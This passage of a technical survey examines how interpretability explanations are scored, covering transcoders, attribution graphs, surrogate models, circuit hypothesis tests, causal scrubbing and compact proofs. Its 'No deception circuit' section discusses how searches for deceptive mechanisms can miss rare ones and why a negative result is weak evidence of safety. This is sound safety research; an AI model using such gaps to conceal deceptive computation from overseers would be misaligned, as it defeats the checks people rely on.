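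Researchers can narrow this gap by building known models with the suspected difficulties, such as backup routes, components that cancel each other out, and heads that depend on a constant signal from outside the circuit. They could then estimate a score's error on some of these models and check whether the estimate holds on held-out ones. Unless it does, they have no basis for applying it to a pretrained model, and even then they would be assuming that the pretrained model has no difficulty they failed to build in.

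## Scores for replacement models and learned features

Some researchers study a language model indirectly by training a more readable model to imitate parts of it, then examining this replacement model. Some scores for replacement models measure how closely their outputs match the original's, and others measure how much of a prediction passes through their readable parts. A replacement model can score well on both and still compute the answer differently from the original.

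### From neurons to attribution graphs

A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes circuits built from neurons hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoder features are usually easier to interpret, but they show what the activations contain, not how the MLP produced them.

Researchers train a transcoder to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that the transcoder's features can replace the MLP's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace a feature's activity back through earlier features and attention heads. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks researchers underrated how radical the change from autoencoders to transcoders was. An autoencoder with readable features won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain, but a transcoder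 can have readable features and a low error while computing the output differently from the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *a*(*k*) holds the activations of the features in layer *k*, and *W*(*k*→*l*) the weights that carry them to layer *l*, the predicted MLP output of layer *l* is

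*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*),

summed over all *k* up to *l*. Training penalises both the prediction error and the activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

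To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed "error nodes" and freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so an ordinary faithfulness score would be perfect by construction.

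An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge's weight is how much one node adds to another. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter to a "say DAG" feature. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

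### Two scores from one matrix

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much influence comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Let *A* be the matrix of these shares, with targets as rows and sources as columns. *A*² then gives the influence along two-step paths, *A*³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

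*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The second form follows because multiplying *I* + *A* + *A*² + … by *I* − *A* cancels every term except *I*. The series ends because edges only run forwards through the model.

Suppose three nodes lead to an output: a token, an error node and a feature. The feature gets 60% of its input from the token and 40% from the error node. The output gets 90% from the feature and 10% directly from the error node.

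| Source | Direct influence on the output | Influence through the feature | Entry in *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Error node | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Feature | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence that travels from the tokens to the output without passing through an error node. In the paper, the score is 0.54. Every path starts at either a token or an error node, so the remaining 0.46 of the influence comes from error nodes.

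The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. Counting only nodes that have inputs, and giving the output itself a weight of 1, the score is

(1 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.90) = 0.76.

Wang and colleagues used "completeness" to mean that a circuit keeps matching the model after further removals. The completeness score for attribution graphs measures something unrelated, and its definition varies. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that the version on the Neuronpedia website counts only features that belong to a group as explained, so regrouping the features can change the score.

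Long paths lower the replacement score but not the completeness score. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.80 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

### What a higher score shows

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, completeness is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness is 0.78 and the replacement score is 0.37.

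Path length could account for most of the gap in replacement scores. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40. The calculation is crude because it uses path lengths from another prompt, but it comes close to the reported scores without assuming that the cross-layer features are much better.

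Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, and that if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. In that case, the cross-layer transcoder would be less faithful than the per-layer one despite scoring better.

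The number of active features matters too. Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored them on the same 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they limit the number of active features.

| How the design limits active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
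| Fixed number in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Fixed total per training batch | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Fixed total per token, shared between layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The transcoder with the worst reconstruction has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which give influence more routes around the error nodes. Only two designs have the same number of features, 360, and the one with better reconstruction also has better scores. Ameisen and colleagues' 0.80 can't be compared with the values near 0.90 in this table because the models and prompts are different.

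A graph can easily get a perfect replacement score and still be close to unreadable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons scores 1.0 because it leaves no error.

Ameisen and colleagues use these scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does badly, rather than treating them as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". One such prompt was a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Both uses compare one graph with another, so they don't depend on what a score of 0.80 means by itself.

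### Why 0.80 is not 80% of the computation

The scores measure how influence is divided among the paths in the graph, so anything the graph leaves out is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

Attention patterns are the clearest case. A model completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the step someone would want explained. A graph could omit this step and still have no error nodes and a completeness of 1.0.

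The same happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945". The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

By default, the graph also omits inactive features, even those whose inactivity helps to produce the answer. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name.

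Taking absolute values can also understate the error's share of the net output. Suppose features add +5.0 and −4.5 to an output, and an error node adds +0.5. The sum is 1.0, and half of it comes from the error. In absolute terms, however, the features account for 9.5 out of 10, so the share from non-error nodes is 0.95.

The graphs people read also contain much less than the full ones. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes with little influence and count them as errors. On another acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The remaining nodes still need labels, and a wrong label doesn't affect the score. Working only from example texts, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

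### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influences in a graph by intervening on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in *B* was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs are useful for deciding which features to investigate. But a rank correlation only compares order, so it doesn't show whether the sizes of the influences are right.

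The test is also less demanding than it looks. The researchers froze attention patterns during their interventions, so the result doesn't cover effects that work by changing those patterns. They add that with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, because it follows from fixed weights. The informative cases are indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third.

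A broader test makes the same change in both models and compares the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause much of the error in size.

Larger transcoders had better replacement and completeness scores, but they matched the direction of the original model's responses slightly less well and their size much less well. A researcher who chose a transcoder by these two graph scores alone would therefore have picked one that imitates those responses less well.

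Individual case studies had better results, partly because their tests were less strict. The researchers usually changed groups of features together, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and checked the direction of the result. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

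### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism even when the right one is simple. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two neurons per input:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs finds this solution easily.

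Olah then repeated one data point, *p*, which is 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. With *p* making up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature of the form

*p* · ReLU( *λ* (*p* · *x*) − *b* ),

which detects *p* and outputs *p*. The ordinary features for those three positions shifted so that they no longer responded to it. The original network has no special treatment for *p*, so this mechanism exists only in the transcoder.

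The training objective favours the memorised solution because it needs only one active feature on *p*, while the correct solution needs three. The table shows what goes wrong elsewhere at the first three positions, with *λ* = 1 and *b* = 2, assuming that the ordinary features stay off near *p*.

| Input | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
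| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder has no error on *p* and is sparser than the correct solution. In the last row, changing one input alters all three of the transcoder's outputs, whereas the original handles each input separately.

This difference appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder's is all ones. Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty to training:

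‖ *J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder) ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries. In this example it is 6, one for each wrong entry off the diagonal. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model, but researchers can estimate the penalty cheaply by comparing how the two matrices act on random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for those positions remained slightly off.

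A transcoder might match the model's Jacobian artificially by learning barely active features with large weights, which change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, its Jacobian includes small side effects from the other nine directions, and Olah sees no reason to reproduce those. He presents all of this as preliminary and with low confidence.

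Olah himself gives a counterargument. A transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which leaves little room for a different algorithm. Similarly, two sorting programs with identical memory after every step are probably the same program. The argument seems weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write to many later layers at once and so skip steps.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match in real transcoders. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from "neuron features", whose input and output weights both closely follow those of a single MLP neuron. The other features together reached only about 0.05. These results make the other features hard to defend as parts of the MLP's own computation. But given Olah's point about side effects, the overall similarity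 of 0.3 doesn't prove that the transcoder uses the wrong mechanism.

### Reconstruction, readability and use

Most work on learned features reports how well the features reconstruct activations, how sparse they are, and how easily a person or a language model can tell what they respond to. Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments suggest that none of these measures reliably shows whether the original model uses the features.

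One study compared transcoders with a simple baseline that keeps only the most active MLP neurons in a layer and applies a trained linear map to them. The baseline reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than the transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour. However, the baseline had an advantage over transcoders trained only on reconstruction, because its linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures, which agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoders outperform neurons.

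A feature that belongs to the model should also reappear when researchers train the transcoder again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million, about 22,000 did, or roughly 2%, and about half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, the features that followed no neuron had barely moved from their random starting weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between start and finish. (In another type, most of the active features did move away.)

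Unstable features can still be readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases and found that the transcoder's best candidate responded most strongly to the phrase in 75.6% of 1,500 cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. The transcoder is the better phrase detector, but the experiment doesn't show whether the original MLP represents those phrases as separate units.

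A probe's score can also mislead. In that experiment, a classifier that used the best neurons to detect the phrases had an average AUROC of 0.988, although hardly any of those neurons responded most strongly to the phrase they were used to detect. On more general tasks, learned features have had trouble beating simple baselines. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks and found no improvement over logistic regression on the ordinary activations.

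Readability scores depend on which examples the evaluator uses. When Shabalin and Piotrowski showed only the texts that activated a unit most strongly, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. As with IIA, an untrained copy of the model would be a useful control, because features learned from it might also be readable.

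Interventions remain the best way to check whether a feature matters. For example, removing the contributions of transcoder features that follow known arithmetic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Companies keep the internals of many widely used models private, so outside researchers sometimes study a whole open model as a replacement and hope that their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

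Their main dataset has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, they recorded the log-odds, which is the logit difference between the two answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and *attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between the two models' changes in log-odds. Both metrics need only the output probabilities, which some closed models provide.

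Across all pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168. Models that give the same answer therefore often differ in which parts of the text support it.

Chlenski and colleagues report a partly trivial cause for the gap. Two models that are usually right will give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which alone produces a strong correlation. Among questions whose answer was "true", the two medians were 0.498 and 0.428. Among those that both models also answered correctly, the order reversed, to 0.214 and 0.559. The description "They agree on what but not on why" fits the pooled data better than any one kind of question.

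Similar attention patterns are even poorer evidence that two models rely on the same information. The open models all distributed attention across the sentences in nearly the same way, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's average attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another model.

An open model can still be informative on selected cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a method that counts shared words. On the other prompts, they were right 47% of the time. Users can tell in advance which group a prompt belongs to, since the sorting depends only on Qwen.

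All of this concerns which parts of the input matter. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it through different circuits. Showing that GPT-4o contains a circuit found in Qwen would require evidence from inside GPT-4o, which outsiders can't collect.

### "No deception circuit"

Concluding that a mechanism is absent may be the most consequential use of a replacement model. Suppose researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism that produces deception and find none. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this doesn't mean the original model has passed a safety test. The two models may compute the same output differently, so the search shows only that the researchers didn't find the mechanism in the replacement.

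An attribution graph could miss a mechanism in several ways. The mechanism could lie in the error nodes, which nobody can interpret, or in the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. It could also be inactive on every prompt in the search, or spread over several features whose labels seem harmless.

Rare mechanisms are especially easy for a transcoder to miss, because it is trained to reconstruct MLP outputs well on average. Suppose a mechanism is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for half the variance in the MLP outputs there. If all tokens have about the same variance, missing the mechanism completely adds only 0.005 percentage points to the transcoder's unexplained variance. This would be undetectable in the total error of the best transcoder for the 18-layer model, which was about 11.5%. A completeness score of 0.80 on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the omission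 either.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often the search would succeed if the mechanism were there. Suppose that researchers initially give a 10% probability to its presence, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds 95% of such mechanisms, a negative result lowers the probability to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.6%.

If a search detects only 10% of deceptive mechanisms, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to 9%. Researchers can't get this detection rate from replacement and completeness scores. They could estimate it by planting deceptive mechanisms in other models and counting how many the search finds, but the narrow training used to plant them leaves conspicuous traces, so the estimate would probably be too high for a mechanism that arose on its own.

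A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one, which gives researchers nothing to intervene on. If the replacement model contains a feature that seems to drive deception, they can change the corresponding activations in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the feature may be an artefact like Olah's memorised point.

Barez and colleagues suggest two ways to strengthen the inference. Researchers could swap internal values in both models to check that they respond alike, and train replacement models to pass this test. Theorists could try to prove an upper limit on how much two models' internal computations can differ when one reconstructs the other to a given accuracy. Such a limit would have to cover inputs outside the training data because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, even a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might have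 learned a fundamentally different function.

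## Statistical tests, scrubbing and proofs

Ranking explanations can't show that the best one is good enough. Some methods instead compare a single explanation with a fixed standard, such as the model's own loss, and produce a verdict, an error rate or a guarantee. These results differ in what they imply about an explanation and which inputs they cover.

### Testing three properties of a circuit

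*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In this paper, that means a probability below 5%.

The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. If it does, each should outscore the other on about half of the inputs. With Δ as the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

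| P(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < 0.1,

which holds if the circuit wins on 40% to 60% of inputs.

In the *independence* test, researchers remove the circuit and score the rest of the model on each input. If only the circuit contributes to the task, these scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The researchers then shuffle the full model's scores many times and measure the relation each time, to see how strong a relation chance alone produces.

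The *minimality* test compares each edge in a circuit with edges that are presumably useless. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They call an original edge unnecessary if, in significantly fewer than 90% of cases, removing it changes the score more than removing a random edge does.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to compiled transformers, and the induction circuit continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model.

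| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (always tied) | Passes (*p* = 1.00) | Passes |
| Induction | 3% (fails) | Passes (*p* = 0.67) | Passes |
| IOI | 24% (fails) | Fails (*p* = 0.01) | Fails |
| Greater-Than | 7% (fails) | Fails (*p* ≈ 0) | Fails |
| Docstring | 10% (fails) | Fails (*p* = 0.01) | Unclear |

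The Docstring entry is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the random ones. The researchers could remove about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth from the IOI circuit without losing faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input fails, while one that scores 5 too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the other half passes. The test also doesn't work for a perfect circuit, since Δ is then always zero. Shi and colleagues counted the compiled circuits as passing because those circuits match their models by design.

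A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a measured dependence of 0.001, the same rounded value as for the IOI and Docstring circuits, which failed. Values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the small sample may partly explain why the induction circuit passed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss real defects.

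A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. It shows that the circuit departs from the ideal for one set of prompts and one kind of ablation. The accompanying software can score hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics card.

### Why random circuits are easy to beat

No circuit found in a trained model met all three ideals, so Shi and colleagues also compared each of these circuits with 100 random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

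A random circuit with 90% of the edges is a weak baseline because it usually lacks at least one edge that the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of random circuits contain all 50.

Random circuits of equal size are an even weaker baseline. Suppose that 20 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges carry out a behaviour, and that circuits with more of these edges are more faithful. A random circuit of 1,000 edges contains 0.6 of them on average, and the chance that it contains ten or more is about one in ten billion. A proposed 1,000-edge circuit with ten of the 20 would therefore be more faithful than almost every random circuit of its size while missing half of the mechanism. Beating random circuits shows that the researchers found something relevant, which is a very low standard for a correct explanation.

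If a circuit beats all 100 random circuits, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that it beats at least about 97% of the random circuits they could have drawn, but not that it beats every one.

Shi and colleagues suggest a more demanding comparison. If the proposed circuit is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains the whole proposed circuit. Researchers can estimate how often random circuits match the proposed circuit's faithfulness and how often they contain it, then compare the two rates. The induction and Docstring circuits performed similarly against random circuits, but the induction circuit came closer to this ideal.

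For IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the proposed circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from another prompt. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Greater damage therefore doesn't mean that a circuit contains more of the mechanism, and Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Random networks as a control

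Another kind of control applies the same method to a randomised network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many kinds of methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

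The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks as well as the real one. The *p*-value is then

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099.

The researchers tried this on probes. In the language model BERT, a probe could tell positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer, but at no layer did it do significantly better than in 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, it did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's own embedding (its initial vector) already carries much of it, and that survives a pass through random layers.

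The choice of control affects how much of a result is credited to a model's layers. To study whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places, researchers randomised its layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. If the control had been random guessing, the layers would have seemed to compute all of the 45% that the embeddings already explained.

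The paper overstates the benefit when it says that full randomisation eliminates all false discoveries of this kind. A test at the 5% level still allows up to one false positive in 20, and researchers usually test many layers. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for any one of 12 layers to be significant, its *p* must be at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 randomised networks.

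A significant result shows that the score depends on something the randomisation destroyed. That is an absolute claim, but it doesn't show that the explanation is right. The paper gives the example of an OR gate, where a circuit with either input alone or with both has zero error. A control that breaks the gate's inputs would support all three circuits. The test requires *B* repetitions of the analysis but no retraining.

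### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test for hypotheses that specify what each part of a model computes. Such a hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. Researchers swap those activations between inputs and measure how much worse the model performs.

One of Redwood's applications was a small model that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A simplified hypothesis about such a model could be that part A checks for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, part B checks that none closes before it opens, and the model answers "balanced" if both checks succeed. For the input "(())", the test goes as follows:

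1. Choose a random sequence with the same result on A's check, such as "))((", and insert its activation at A.
2. Choose a random sequence with the same result on B's check, such as "(()(", and insert its activation at B.
3. Give every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant its activation from a random sequence.
4. Run the rest of the model, record the loss, and repeat for many inputs.

If A only compares the two counts, "))((" is as good a source as "(())". But if A also registers the order, the swap inserts wrong information, so the loss should rise.

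Researchers often summarise the result as the share of the loss recovered,

(*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)) / (*L*(random) − *L*(model)),

where *L*(random) is the loss when the output comes from an unrelated input. With losses of 0.9 for random outputs, 0.3 after scrubbing and 0.1 for the intact model, the hypothesis recovers 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

The recovered percentage compares the scrubbed model's performance with the original model's, averaged over the chosen inputs. A score of 75% doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains 75% of the mechanism. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one indivisible part recovers 100% because it leaves nothing to swap, yet it explains nothing. To interpret the percentage, readers also need to know how specific the hypothesis is.

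### How a false hypothesis can recover all of the loss

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. Suppose a model's logit difference in favour of the right answer is 2 + *n*, where *n* is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, depending on an irrelevant detail such as the first name. A researcher claims that the component producing *n* has no effect, and scrubs it by replacing its value with its value from a random prompt.

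| *n* on this prompt | Inserted *n* | Model's loss | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Average | | 0.181 | 0.181 |

The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the component changes the logit difference on every prompt. This happens because scrubbing harms a quarter of the cases and helps another quarter by the same amount, so the effects cancel out in the average loss. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt, for example with KL divergence, would reveal the error.

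A second kind of cancellation can go undetected even with that comparison. If one component adds *n* and another subtracts it, replacements taken from the same prompt cancel just as the original values did. Taking the replacements from different prompts would break the cancellation about half the time.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe causal scrubbing as evaluating what information is present at every part of a model and how it combines to produce a behaviour. But the method evaluates this only through the final output, without comparing intermediate results with those the hypothesis predicts. It requires extra runs for the swapped activations and, above all, the work of stating what every relevant part computes.

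### Checking each step of an interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) checks the intermediate results directly. The analyst writes the interpretation as a program with as many steps as the model has components. For each step, the analyst supplies one function that translates activations into the program's symbols and another that translates symbols back into activations. The interpretation must then satisfy four axioms.

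| Axiom | What has to hold at every step |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Running the program from the start gives the symbols found in the model at that point. |
| Component equivalence | Starting from the model's symbols just before the step, running that step alone gives the model's symbols just after it. |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing everything in the model up to that point with the program leaves the final answer unchanged. |
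| Component replaceability | Replacing only that step leaves the final answer unchanged. |

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − *ε* on inputs from a stated distribution. The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the component axioms alone do not rule out the program making an error on every input.

In the main case study, a two-layer transformer decides whether a logical formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" can be made true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model is right 99.76% of the time. According to the interpretation, the first layer collects each clause. Then 34 neurons in the second layer test whether particular assignments of true and false satisfy the formula, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

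Palumbo and colleagues tried two accounts of what makes those neurons active. The simple account gives each neuron a list of assignments, any of which activates it. The detailed account uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for each error rate.

| Axiom | Collecting clauses | Neurons, detailed account | Neurons, simple account |
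|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

A test based only on outputs would have ranked the simple account higher because it preserves the answer better, even though it predicts the neurons less accurately. The 18.2% error rate is less bad than it sounds, because a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons is predicted wrongly.

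The results also depend partly on the translations. When the researchers converted symbols back into activations, they had to set active neurons above the threshold for counting as active. Without this adjustment, replacing the steps with the detailed account changed up to 24.9% of the answers instead of 1.3%.

They had a similar problem with a published interpretation of a model that adds numbers modulo 113. The interpretation passed with an error rate of at most 0.03% when they treated two intermediate states as equal if both had the same downstream effects. When they instead rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, the error rate for the second step was 100%. A reader has to know the translation to interpret the score, as with the maps used to compute IIA.

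These are absolute error rates with confidence intervals, and they apply to formulas drawn the same way as the test set. Nobody has shown which value of *ε* is good enough. The statistical check takes little compute, but an analyst has to build two translations for each step. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

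A proof removes the sampling error altogether. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model to derive a lower bound on its accuracy that holds over the whole input distribution. They write a program *C* that computes a number from the weights, and prove that for any model of this type

*C*(weights) ≤ average accuracy.

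Running *C* on a particular model gives a guaranteed lower bound on that model's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be low.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights, calculated from the stated dimensions. The models work by attending most to the largest number and copying it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the maximum gets roughly 230,000 times as much as a number ten below it.

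The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences and requires no explanation of how the model works. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence 5, 60, 12, 30, it checks versions that contain 60, the final 30, and copies of either 5 or 12. If the model is right on all these versions, it must be right on the original.

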